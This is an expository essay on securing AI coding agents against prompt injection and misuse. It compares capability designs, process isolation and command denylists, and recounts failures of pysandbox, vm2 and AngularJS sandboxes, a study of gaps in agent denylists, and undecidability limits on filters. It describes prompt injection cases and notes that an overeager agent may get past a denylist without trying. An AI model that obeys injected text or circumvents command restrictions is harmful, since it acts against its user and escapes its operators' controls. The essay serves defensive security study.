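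1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a license to write to any file in that directory.
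3. The same directory held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The system saw the compiler's license and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considers several ways the compiler could have checked the file name. It couldn't refuse every name in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every name in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to it. It could have refused the name of the billing file, but this would be a denylist, and someone would have to update it for each new sensitive file.

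A tighter allowlist wouldn't have solved the problem either. If the license had covered only STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics. The operating system couldn't forbid the compiler to write to STAT, because that was the purpose of the license. The legitimate write and the harmful one involve the same program and the same file, so a check based only on those can't distinguish them.

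Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its license and its user, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two. With that change, the system would have refused to let the compiler open the billing file on the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the fix didn't cover authority over things other than files.

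With capabilities, the compiler would use its own capability for STAT to write its statistics, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for another file to write that output to. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass. Typing the file's name wouldn't give the compiler access either, because the compiler would no longer open files by name. The billing file would therefore be protected without anyone having to list the sensitive files.

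Hardy had a stake in capability systems because he worked for Key Logic, which developed a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. His claim that such systems are usually smaller than their rivals comes from his own experience of building them, but his argument about the compiler doesn't depend on that claim.

An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler, because it has its user's authority and reads text from strangers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the agency cautions that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models.

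One likely reason is that the compiler's programmer can decide in advance which capability to use for each kind of output. A language model makes that choice anew each time, based on everything it has read, so a stranger's text can lead it to misuse a capability its user gave it. Capabilities limit the damage from such misuse, but they don't prevent the model from being misled.

### The object-capability rules

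A programming language can apply the same idea to the parts of a single program. Many programs consist of objects, which are bundles of code and private data that interact by sending each other messages. In Miller's object-capability model, an object can affect the outside world only by sending messages to objects it has references to. It can get a reference to another object in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it had the reference from the start.
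- **Parenthood:** it created the other object.
- **Endowment:** its own creator had the reference and built it in.
- **Introduction:** a third object with references to both sends it the reference in a message.

In an object-capability system, code can use only what it created or was given, and nothing powerful is available globally. Miller summarizes the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no chain of references between them and nothing else has references to both, they can never interact. A reviewer can therefore work out the most that untrusted code could do by tracing references, without reading the code.

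Programmers can also create weaker capabilities from stronger ones. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) gives the example of a log object with some private text and a single operation that adds to it. Code with a reference to the log can add entries but can't change or delete them. A reviewer can confirm this by reading only the few lines that define the log.

Miller uses a design that Redell published in 1974 to answer critics who argue that a capability cannot be taken back because a reference gives full and permanent access. Suppose a user wants to lend an agent a mailbox for an hour. The user gives the agent a reference to a small forwarding object instead of the mailbox. The object passes messages to the mailbox while a switch is on, and the user keeps the switch and turns it off after an hour. This fails if the mailbox ever sends the agent a direct reference to itself, so Miller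 also describes a version that puts a forwarding object around every reference passed in either direction.

### What a language has to give up

These guarantees depend on what code cannot do, so turning an existing language into an object-capability language is largely a matter of removing features. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, has to remove several abilities that ordinary Java programs have. Ordinary programs can call native code, which isn't bound by Java's rules. They can also use a feature called reflection to get at an object's private data, which would let any code with a reference to the log rewrite its entries. Java's global variables can give the whole program access to a powerful object, and the standard library lets any code open any file that the Java process can open.

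Joe-E removes features that let code reach inside objects, allows only unchangeable data in global variables, and gives programs only a safe part of the standard library. Choosing the safe part means writing an allowlist, and a mistake in it could undo the guarantees. However, the language's designers can do this work once for all programs, while the author of an agent's allowlist may have to repeat it for each task.

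A program can safely run code from strangers if it grants that code only the authority it needs. Mettler and colleagues describe an image viewer that uses downloaded decoders for different file formats. Each decoder receives the bytes of a file and returns a picture, and Joe-E checks that it can't store anything between calls. A malicious decoder can return the wrong picture, but it can't open files, use the network or leak data from one image into another.

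The main drawback is that most existing Java code isn't valid Joe-E, and Mettler and colleagues don't try to make conversion easy. An ordinary Java program can use Joe-E plugins, but its own code remains unrestricted and needs as much review as before. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which usually have to work with a project's existing code.

### What the JavaScript proofs show

Tracing references works only if a language gives code no other way to gain access. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) set out to prove that parts of JavaScript meet this condition. They were concerned with web pages that combine programs from several untrusted sources, such as Facebook applications. They had found ways for untrusted code to escape from two restricted versions of JavaScript, Yahoo's ADsafe and Facebook's FBJS, and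 wanted a stronger guarantee than careful design.

Suppose a page runs a program $t$ and later a program $u$. Let $H$ be the contents of memory before $t$ runs and $K$ the contents afterward. Maffeis and colleagues write $\text{act}(H)$ for the set of all possible reads and writes on $H$. The authority of $u$, written $\text{auth}(H,u)$, is a subset of these that includes every one $u$ can perform and possibly some it can't. One program can influence another if it can write to a place that the other can read.

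They call a language authority safe if it meets two conditions. First, if nothing $t$ does can influence $u$, then $u$ has the same authority afterward as before. Second, if $t$ does influence $u$, the new authority of $u$ has a limit:

$$\text{auth}(K,u) \subseteq \text{auth}(H,u) \cup \text{auth}(H,t) \cup (\text{act}(K) \setminus \text{act}(H))$$

In words, $u$ can end up with at most the authority it already had, the authority of $t$, and access to things that didn't exist before $t$ ran. So a program can gain authority over something that already exists only from another program that has that authority.

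They then prove that, in an authority-safe language, the programs on a page are isolated if none initially has the authority to influence a later one or to do anything forbidden. They also prove that every language that follows their formal version of the capability rules is authority safe, and that the core of Cajita, a restricted JavaScript from Google's Caja project, follows those rules.

Cajita achieves this by giving up a lot of ordinary JavaScript. A program can't use global variables, so the page has to pass it each object it needs. It also has to read and change an object's properties through two functions that check every access. Existing programs are hard to convert by hand. Caja could translate them automatically from a more familiar language, but the translated programs ran much more slowly than programs written directly in Cajita.

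The proof covers only ECMAScript 3, an old version of JavaScript, and programs that run one after another with no randomness. Cajita had no formal specification, so Maffeis and colleagues worked out a simplified one from the software. They proved that the design in this specification was safe, assuming that its two checking functions behave correctly, but they did not prove that Google's implementation was safe. Their definition of isolation covers only access to memory, so a program that runs forever and keeps every later program from starting still counts as isolated.

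Another of their results weakens the case that safety requires capabilities. They prove that a second subset of JavaScript, called Js, is also authority safe, although it uses a denylist of property names instead of following the object-capability model. Js even allows some features that Cajita forbids. But Js supplements the denylist by rewriting programs to check computed names as they run, making nearly all of the language's built-in objects read-only, and banning a few dangerous features outright. The researchers could also account for every other way to reach a forbidden property because they had a complete mathematical description of the language, and the author of a denylist for shell commands has nothing comparable.

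In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens (2016) point out a limitation of proofs that only trace references. Suppose a web page gives an advertisement a wrapper object that allows changes to one small part of the page. The wrapper holds a reference that leads to the rest of the page, so someone who only traced references would conclude that the advertisement might reach everything, even though the wrapper's code would prevent this. Devriese and colleagues developed a method that accounts for the wrapper's behavior and used it to verify examples of this kind in a simplified model of JavaScript. This matters because many useful capabilities, including the append-only log, are wrappers around something more powerful.

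The Caja work has since continued outside Google under the names Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript, according to *Google Caja*, a page by a former team member.

### Isolation as a coarser grant

Isolation applies the same idea to a whole process, meaning a running program with its own memory. The process can't reach the memory of other processes, and it has to go through the kernel to open a file, contact another computer or start a program. Whoever sets up the boundary can therefore grant it access to specific files and network destinations and the right to start specific programs, and have the operating system block everything else. The same limits have to apply to any program the process starts, or it could escape them by starting a helper.

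Such a grant is often an allowlist of resources, so, as with the password file, its author doesn't have to predict which programs the agent will use. Isolation also works with existing software in any language, a major advantage over Joe-E and Cajita.

But isolation gives everything inside the boundary the same authority. Suppose a coding agent can read a project folder and connect to a website that hosts software libraries. If the agent installs a library, the library's setup script can also read the folder, and can send its contents to the website if the site accepts uploads. An object-capability program could give the part that downloads libraries access to the website but not the folder, and do the reverse for the part that runs tests. Separate processes can divide authority in a similar way, but someone has to set up each one and arrange how they share data.

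Isolation also has the drawback that Miller saw in fixed grants, because the boundary usually has to allow everything the agent might need at any point in the task. Programs inside the boundary typically open files by name, using whatever rights the whole process has, so an attacker could still trick a compiler like Tymshare's into overwriting any file within the boundary that the compiler had the right to change.

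### When an agent has read untrusted text

An agent given only the authority its task needs can still misuse that authority. For example, an assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send messages itself, so a stranger might persuade it to send out something private.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger consequential actions, meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no access to tools that could leak secrets or damage the system. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they suggest building agents that can do less.

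"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six ways to limit an agent to the authority its task needs. In the simplest, the model translates a user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the right settings page.

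A more flexible agent makes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add another step or change the recipient.

Other designs divide the work between models with different authority. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one model does everything, instructions in a malicious file might get it to send other files to an attacker. The researchers propose having a separate model, with no access to harmful tools, read each file and answer only whether it contains an invoice. At this stage, an attacker could then do no more than get a malicious file mistaken for an invoice, and they could achieve the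 same thing by planting a real invoice.

The dual-model design is more general. One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads the text but has no tools. If the second model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The first model can then ask the software to send a message to that label without seeing the address. This separation keeps the document from determining which tools the system uses, but a malicious document could still supply the wrong address. CaMeL, a system for agents, extends the design by having the first model write a complete program. Of the six designs, the researchers apply only the dual-model design to a software engineering agent. They also recommend that agents of any design run their actions in a sandbox where possible.

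The principle assumes that the danger comes from the input. If the model itself is untrusted, it could write a harmful plan before reading any documents, so its operators would also have to limit the tools available to the planning model.

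## Can a list of forbidden operations be completed?

Dividing an agent's authority takes a lot of design work, so it is easier to give untrusted code an ordinary working environment and forbid the dangerous parts. Programmers have tried this inside programming languages since at least the mid-1990s, and attackers and researchers have since looked for dangerous parts the programmers forgot to forbid. Their findings are the longest available test of whether a denylist can be completed.

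### Python's first restricted mode

Python once came with two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. According to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, both had known bugs, and a redesign of Python's classes made matters worse. Python's developers removed the modules in version 2.3 so that users wouldn't have a false sense of security.

One contributor to the wiki, who had used rexec in 1995 and 1996, remembered that it restricted which modules a program could load. Another, Michael Chermside, explained that such restrictions are hard to enforce in Python because the language lets code inspect any object it receives, an ability called introspection. If a trusted program passed one open file to untrusted code, that code could look up the object's type and use it to open any other file.

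So an open file in Python, unlike the one in the Unix copying example, was not a capability, because it also gave code access to the general means of opening files. Chermside warned that fixing such holes one at a time is a poor approach, because there are usually other holes that nobody has considered.

### Three years of pysandbox

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Victor Stinner (2013), one of Python's developers, traces his pysandbox project to a small sandbox by a developer called Tav, which hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code. Tav challenged Python's core developers to break it, and it was soon broken. Stinner still thought the idea was promising and added more protections. Coghlan (2013), in a reply with the same title, recalls that several colleagues had said a replacement for rexec and Bastion wouldn't work, and that Stinner set out to prove them wrong.

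Stinner released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010 and used it in a chat bot that ran Python code for visitors to a French Python channel. Most of the bot's users were hackers looking for holes. Over the next three years, they and others found plenty:

1. After three months, someone found that untrusted code could change Python's table of built-in functions and use this to tamper with the sandbox. Stinner blocked the common ways of removing an item from a table.
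2. Just after this fix, someone found another way to change the same table. Stinner blocked that too.
3. Seven months later, there were more problems. Stinner removed the time limit because it didn't work on slow functions written in C. He also blocked an attribute that could crash the interpreter, but had to unblock it for Python 2.5 because of a different bug.
4. In fall 2013, a public security challenge targeted pysandbox, and participants found two holes in less than a day.

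The first of these two holes let untrusted code read files. Stinner had blocked the functions that open files, but the code could still cause a Python error whose message included a line from a file. The second hole let the code reach the trusted program's own data through the debugging information that Python attaches to an error. Stinner fixed both in version 1.5.1 by blocking the features involved.

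By then Stinner had concluded that the design itself was wrong. Blocking the functions that open files isn't enough if functions meant for other purposes can also reach the file system, and in his words, "a single bug is enough to escape the whole sandbox." To find all of those functions, he would have had to review the whole interpreter, and just two directories of Python 3.4's source code contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

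The patches also restricted what untrusted code could do, which made pysandbox harder to use, but they never made it secure. Untrusted code could no longer delete an item from a dictionary, a basic Python operation, and users couldn't turn off individual protections because each one closed a hole. Stinner started a version that ran untrusted code in a separate process. This made it easier to limit time and memory, but the trusted program could no longer share an object without first converting it to plain data. He decided that pysandbox was unusable in practice for anything much more complex than simple arithmetic.

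Stinner wrote pysandbox in his free time, so a larger team might have found more of its holes. He accepts that a lot more work might produce enough protections, but expects the result would be unusable.

In a message that Coghlan quotes, Josiah Carlson, another Python programmer, agreed that removing dangerous features from a complete language is "a game of whack-a-mole". But he thought a Python sandbox was possible if its author began with nothing and exposed only what was safe. He admitted that this would more or less mean writing a new version of Python.

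Python Security, a set of notes for Python programmers, now advises putting CPython, the standard version of the language, inside a sandbox rather than building any sandbox inside CPython. One reason is that Python has many convenient features that run code as a side effect. Even some quoted text makes Python load a module. Python's developers don't treat this as a flaw, because they assume anyone who can run arbitrary Python code already has nearly full access to the system.

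### The AngularJS expression sandbox

AngularJS, a framework for building web applications, used a denylist for a much narrower purpose. A page written with AngularJS can contain short expressions, which the framework evaluates and replaces with their results. A sandbox stopped these expressions from reaching certain objects, such as the one representing the browser window.

Researchers repeatedly found ways around the AngularJS expression sandbox. According to Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass*, the developers patched the first publicly known bypass in version 1.2.0 and were still patching new ones in version 1.5.0. They removed the sandbox in version 1.6.

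Google maintained that the sandbox had never been a security feature. Its purpose was to encourage good program structure, for example by making it harder for page templates to depend on global variables. The repeated escapes are weaker evidence than the history of pysandbox, because Google's developers weren't trying to make the sandbox withstand attackers.

Google also claims that even a perfect sandbox could not have been a security boundary, and this point matters more for agents. An attacker who can get AngularJS to evaluate an expression can already use everything the application exposes to its expressions, and can change the application's state in ways its owner didn't intend. In a shopping application, the attacker might change the contents of a customer's cart. Google's reward program for security researchers therefore treats being able to insert an expression as equivalent to being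 able to run a script in the page, so a researcher can earn the full reward without escaping the sandbox.

Even if an agent's denylist blocks every forbidden command, an adversary can misuse the commands and data that remain. Capability designs don't solve this either, but they require someone to decide what the agent can reach, whereas someone writing a denylist can leave most of it unexamined.

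### vm2

JavaScript programs outside the browser often run on Node.js, which lets them use files, the network and other programs. The vm2 library lets a Node.js application run untrusted JavaScript within its own process. The library's maintainers explain that proxies between the application and the untrusted code intercept every interaction.

This resembles Miller's design, in which a forwarding object surrounds every reference that passes between two programs. But that design is for languages where an object gives access only to what its author chose to expose. In ordinary JavaScript, an object also gives access to the functions that created it and to ancestors it shares with other objects, and even an error can lead back to the trusted program. The proxies have to intercept all these routes, so in effect they are a denylist, and any route the maintainers haven't thought of stays open.

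vm2 also controls which of Node.js's built-in modules the untrusted code can load. By default, it allows none, and a developer can list the ones to permit. A developer can also allow all of them with a wildcard and then exclude some by name, which turns the allowlist into a denylist. The maintainers warn that the wildcard can be dangerous because Node.js may add modules later. vm2 has its own list of dangerous modules as well, which it blocks even if the developer has allowed them.

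In April 2023, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) warned of two holes that let untrusted code run anything on the host machine. One affected versions up to 3.9.15 and the other versions up to 3.9.16, so the release that closed the first hole still contained the second. The next release, 3.9.17, had an escape of its own. vm2's creator, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project in mid-2023, shortly after someone found another critical hole that never got a fix. According to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, he stopped because he could no longer keep up with the growing complexity of Node.js. He recommended switching to a different library, which runs untrusted code in a separate JavaScript engine instance with its own memory.

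In late October 2025, Simek resumed work on vm2 under the title "Resurrection", without explaining what had changed. The next critical hole became public on January 26, 2026. It involved promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that aren't ready yet. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, explains that vm2 cleaned up what untrusted code received from one type of promise but not from a second. The entry rates the hole's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

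On May 7, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *VM2 Node.js Library security advisory (AV26-432)* (2026) urged users to install fixes for another group of critical vulnerabilities, which Simek had announced three days earlier. Two releases later, version 3.11.4 fixed several more, including some that were caused directly by gaps in lists.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-47141* (2026) describes one of these gaps. vm2's list of dangerous modules lacked three that let code observe activity throughout the process. If a developer had allowed these modules, untrusted code could see the application's data, possibly including its web traffic. The flaw didn't let code out of the sandbox, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47141* (2026) rates its severity as medium (6.9).

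The same list had a much worse gap, which OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026) rates at the maximum severity of 10. The list blocked several modules that could run code outside the sandbox but missed two others, one of which was another form of a module already on the list.

Developers' own lists could fail in a similar way. OSV's *CVE-2026-47139* (2026) reports that even if a developer excluded every public networking module, untrusted code could still connect through internal modules that Node.js uses for web traffic.

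The fix for the observation gap was also incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* shows that the maintainers described the whole category of process-wide modules when they made the fix, but their code listed only four of them. A later report found two more. Another report states that, before version 3.12.1, the list of dangerous modules omitted the standard module for starting other programs, which exposed developers who had allowed every module or that one by name.

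By early December 2026, GitLab's list had 45 entries for the year, compared with four for 2023 and two for 2022. The true total for 2026 is at least 46, because the list omits CVE-2026-47140. About a dozen of the entries describe ways around earlier fixes, or fixes that the maintainers had applied incompletely. On September 27, the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) reported the latest critical flaw with a clear date, which is in the part of vm2 that decides which outside packages code may load.

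The increase in entries doesn't prove that vm2 got worse, because more people may have been looking for holes in 2026. Some entries describe ways to exceed a time or memory limit or crash the application, which is less serious than an escape. Many affect only developers who allowed a particular module, and some concern vm2's allowlists. But several of the escapes work against the default configuration.

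In their introduction to vm2, the maintainers warn that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future." They recommend stronger isolation for anyone running code from completely untrusted sources.

### Why the lists kept failing

A denylist names particular ways of doing something, but its author usually wants to prevent the effect. Stinner wanted to stop untrusted code from reading files, so he blocked the functions meant for reading them. He couldn't block every way of reading a file, because the interpreter has no single point where all of them pass a check that can identify the code making the request. The operating system does have such a point for each process.

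Introspection adds many more routes, because almost any object in Python or JavaScript can lead to others. This helps programmers debug programs and write flexible libraries, but it also means that a harmless object can be the first step toward a dangerous one. A sandbox's author therefore has to consider chains of steps as well as individual features, and the number of possible chains grows very quickly. Error handling was a weak point in both pysandbox and vm2, probably because an error carries information about what the program was doing when it happened.

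The list also has to be updated as the platform changes. Python's redesign of classes weakened a sandbox that already had holes. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) described a critical escape from vm2 that depended on a newer feature of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code alongside JavaScript. vm2's maintainers removed access to that feature, but researchers later reached the same weakness through another part of WebAssembly on Node.js 26. vm2 also checked for a fixed set of special names that Node.js uses internally. The set was correct when it was written, but a recent version of Node.js had two names that weren't in it.

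Maffeis and colleagues proved that a JavaScript subset relying partly on a denylist was safe, so none of this proves that a denylist can never be complete. But they had a full description of an old version of the language. The pysandbox and vm2 projects were meant to support most features of languages that were still changing, so neither could rely on a full description or a stable platform.

### Denylists for coding agents

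A coding agent's denylist forbids shell commands instead of language features, but it similarly starts with a complete working environment and removes a few items. Chen and Lin measured how complete these lists are. Their sample of 1,709 lists contains 1,000 for Claude Code, chosen at random, as well as 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex.

They looked at seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Since they couldn't interview every author, they inferred each author's aims from the list. If a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, they assume that its author wanted to prevent the operation. They call the list incomplete for that operation if another command on the same machine can perform it without matching any rule. For an operation $o$, the rate they report is

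$$\frac{\text{number of lists that block } o \text{ incompletely}}{\text{number of lists that block } o \text{ at all}}$$

The rate ranged from 69.0% for the operation with the best lists to 98.6% for the one with the worst. For instance, the six-rule list for protecting password files counts as incomplete for reading. Chen and Lin ran each command in a sandbox and counted a gap only if the command had the forbidden effect.

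The rates were high for all three agents and for both obscure and popular projects. Projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations. However, only 11 of the lists came from such projects, which is too few to tell whether experienced teams write better lists. Expertise doesn't guarantee a complete list, since Chen and Lin also found a gap in one that Anthropic builds into Claude Code's auto mode. That list is meant to ensure that commands that can run arbitrary code go to the classifier even if a user has allowed them. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic.

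Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. One is that the lists' authors don't know all the commands on their machines. If so, the lists should miss less popular commands more often. They did for every operation except deleting, where popularity made almost no difference.

Another explanation is that authors leave out versatile commands on purpose because they need them for other work. Commands that can perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one. The difference is statistically significant, but it isn't strong evidence that the omissions were deliberate, because a command that can do more things has more chances to get past a list either way.

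Chen and Lin reject the third explanation, that list authors overlook commands whose dangerous uses are hidden. They grouped commands by whether their short, community-written help pages mention an operation. Across all operations, 40.1% of the commands whose pages mention the operation were gaps in at least one list, compared with 5.7% of those whose pages don't. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. They conclude that list authors mostly miss commands whose uses are documented openly.

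These figures are the percentages of commands in each group that turned out to be gaps, so the second group could still contain most of the gaps if it is much larger than the first. But they do show that an author could have found many of the gaps by reading a short help page.

**Repairs.** Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands each list would have to block. They used a basic installation of Debian, a common version of Linux:

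| Operation | Additional commands to block, on average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Creating a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Writing to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Deleting a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Changing permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

A list needed 180 more commands on average, and 603 in the worst case, to fully block every operation it targeted. This average is lower than the figure for reading alone because many lists don't try to prevent reading. The lists have only about eight rules each, so most repairs would make them many times longer.

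The difficulty of completing a denylist varies a lot between operations. Someone could plausibly add three commands to a list that restricts permission changes, at least on a machine where nobody installs new software. Reading is far harder to restrict because so many ordinary programs have to read files.

Defenders could automate some of this work. The entire evaluation took three hours and $25 in model use, so an organization could afford to run a similar search on its own machines. But Chen and Lin say their search finds only some of the gaps, so a list repaired this way might still be incomplete. The organization would also have to recheck the list after each software installation. Blocking every versatile command would bring back pysandbox's other problem, because the agent needs many of those commands for its work.

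The study covers only file operations, not network operations such as sending secrets to an attacker. It used one version of Linux, and most of its lists came from projects with few users. The search probably missed some gaps, so the true rates and the work needed to repair the lists are probably higher than reported.

The assumption about authors' aims could make the lists look worse than they are. An author who blocks the most common command for deleting files may only want to prevent a familiar accident, not deletion by every possible means, but that list would still count as incomplete in the study. This matters less if the adversary knows the list, as Chen and Lin reasonably assume, since projects often publish the list with their code.

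### What a leaky layer is worth

Defenders of denylists can accept all of these findings and still argue that an incomplete list reduces harm. The maintainers of vm2 take this view of their own software. They say it should never be the only defense, but that it can be suitable for code from relatively trusted authors when combined with other protections, such as network and file system restrictions.

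How well this argument works depends on who is making the requests. A list that covers the commands behind nine out of ten accidental deletions will prevent about that share of accidents, even though dozens of other commands can delete files. But an adversary looking for one of those other commands will get past the list nearly every time.

People were looking for gaps in the language sandboxes, and one missed route was usually enough to defeat a sandbox. The modules missing from the list in CVE-2026-47141 exposed data but left the rest of the sandbox intact. In the worst cases, the untrusted code got all the rights of the application around it, and the other items on the list no longer mattered. If that application ran inside a container with few privileges, the container would still limit the damage, but it would have done so without the denylist too, so against a capable adversary the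 denylist mostly just delays an attack.

There is much less evidence on accidents. Neither Chen and Lin nor the people who broke the sandboxes measured how many honest mistakes a denylist prevents. A short list very plausibly prevents many of them, since honest mistakes usually involve ordinary commands.

A leaky layer can also do harm if people trust it too much, which is why Python's developers removed rexec and Bastion. Several companies contacted Stinner about using pysandbox in their web applications, although he considered it a hobby project. Anyone who kept using vm2 after mid-2023 relied for more than two years on an unmaintained sandbox with a publicly known critical hole. In its report on the January 2026 vulnerability, heise warned that some users might not have noticed that the project had ended and might still be running old versions full of holes.

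An overeager agent getting past a denylist falls somewhere between an accident and an attack. The agent can probably use many more commands than the list's author knows, so it may get around the list without trying to.

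## Can a check on text tell what the text will do?

An agent can get around a denylist of commands because the list identifies commands by their text, while its author wants to block certain effects. A smarter check might analyze a command or script to determine its effects before it runs. Mathematical results from the 1930s and 1950s imply that no such check can be right about every program, but they rule out fewer useful checks than people sometimes assume.

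### What the check reads and what the machine runs

A text has no effect until some program interprets it. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) argues that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because information "only has meaning in its interpretation". When an agent asks to run a shell command, the harness interprets the text to check it, and the shell then interprets it again to run it. If the two interpretations differ, the harness approves one action and the shell performs another. According to *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), security advisories for several coding-agent tools in October 2026 shared this pattern, in which the software checked something other than what eventually ran.

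Developers can fix each mismatch, for example by making the harness read commands exactly as the shell does. But a command's effect also depends on things outside its text, such as the current contents of any files it runs. A check with access to those files and everything else that affects the result would still have to work out what running the command would do.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing asked whether an algorithm could take any program and determine whether it will eventually stop, or halt, instead of running forever. Simply running the program isn't enough. As Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains, a program that is still going after a million steps might stop at the next one. Turing proved that no other method works for every program either. Evans gives an informal version of the proof:

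1. Suppose a program called HALTS can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.
2. Someone could then write a program that runs HALTS on its own text and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "halts", it runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it halts.
3. Either answer is wrong, so HALTS can't exist.

A perfect check for a forbidden action would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. Suppose the forbidden action is deleting a project's files, and let $P$ be any program:

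1. Write a new program, $f(P)$, that first runs $P$ and then deletes the files.
2. While $P$ runs, redirect any changes it makes to a temporary copy of the files. Otherwise $P$ might delete the real files itself and then run forever, which would spoil the test.
3. The new program now deletes the real files if $P$ halts, and leaves them alone if $P$ runs forever.
4. Use the check to find out whether the new program will delete the files. The answer also reveals whether $P$ halts, which no algorithm can always determine.

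In symbols, the construction guarantees that

$$P \text{ halts} \iff f(P) \text{ performs the forbidden action}$$

The same argument works for other actions. In 1953, H. G. Rice proved a general theorem about questions that concern what a program does rather than how it is written. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for all programs. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

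Programs that don't refer to themselves can also cause this difficulty. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is therefore harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test, and the tests ran it for up to a million steps.

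It is harder to prove that a program is harmless than that it is harmful. Running a program until it performs a forbidden action proves that it does, but no amount of running can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper with two lists, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs, where every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a rule against a certain action, the forbidden list can include every program that performs the action, but the permitted list can't include every program that never does. Lengthening the permitted list doesn't solve this, because any such list that takes $n$ bits to write down and contains no forbidden programs leaves out some harmless program only about $n$ bits long.

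This doesn't help a gatekeeper who uses a denylist and has to decide before the program runs. If the program is harmless, the search for evidence of harm never ends, and the gatekeeper can't tell when to give up. Neither a denylist nor an allowlist can be complete for some other rules, such as that a program's output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request.

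### From viruses to language models

Cohen's 1987 paper applied this kind of argument to computer viruses, which he defined as programs that modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of themselves. His proof, which also appears in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, resembles Turing's. If a perfect virus detector existed, a program could run it on itself and infect other files only if the detector classified it as harmless, so the detector would be wrong either way.

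Cohen also doubted that watching a program's behavior would be enough. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, even though it does nothing wrong. Whether a compilation does harm depends on the source code the compiler receives, so judging the behavior means judging a text again. He didn't think this made detection pointless, because for any particular virus there is some method that detects it.

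In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to filters on language models. Models write programs, and a developer may want to block the ones that would act as malware. A filter that did this perfectly would have to decide what any program does, which Rice's theorem rules out. Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because outputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

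They also prove a result that does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a reversible code. A forbidden text should stay forbidden when the model encodes it, since the user can decode it. But if the filter can't determine which codes the user knows, any harmless-looking text might be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that must block everything the user might be able to decode into something forbidden therefore has to permit either everything or nothing.

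This standard is very demanding. With a suitable code, a greeting could stand for a page of dangerous instructions, but the user would already have those instructions, because the code would contain them. This objection is weaker for encryption, where a short key can unlock a long message. The result also matters less for shell commands than for answers to people, because the filter's designer can know exactly which program will interpret a command.

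Glukhov and colleagues also warn that a user can ask for several harmless pieces separately and assemble them into something forbidden. A filter that checks each output alone can't prevent this, even if it classifies every output correctly.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* traces the difficulty of predicting what an agent will do to the loop in which it runs a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action. The language model alone doesn't create the difficulty, since it produces each piece of text with a limited amount of computation. But an agent could run a harmless program and make a dangerous request as soon as the program finishes. Even someone who understands the model completely would have to predict whether the program halts to know whether the agent will ever make that request. The paper also shows that agents that are each provably safe alone can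 behave unsafely as a group.

### When a guard can be exact

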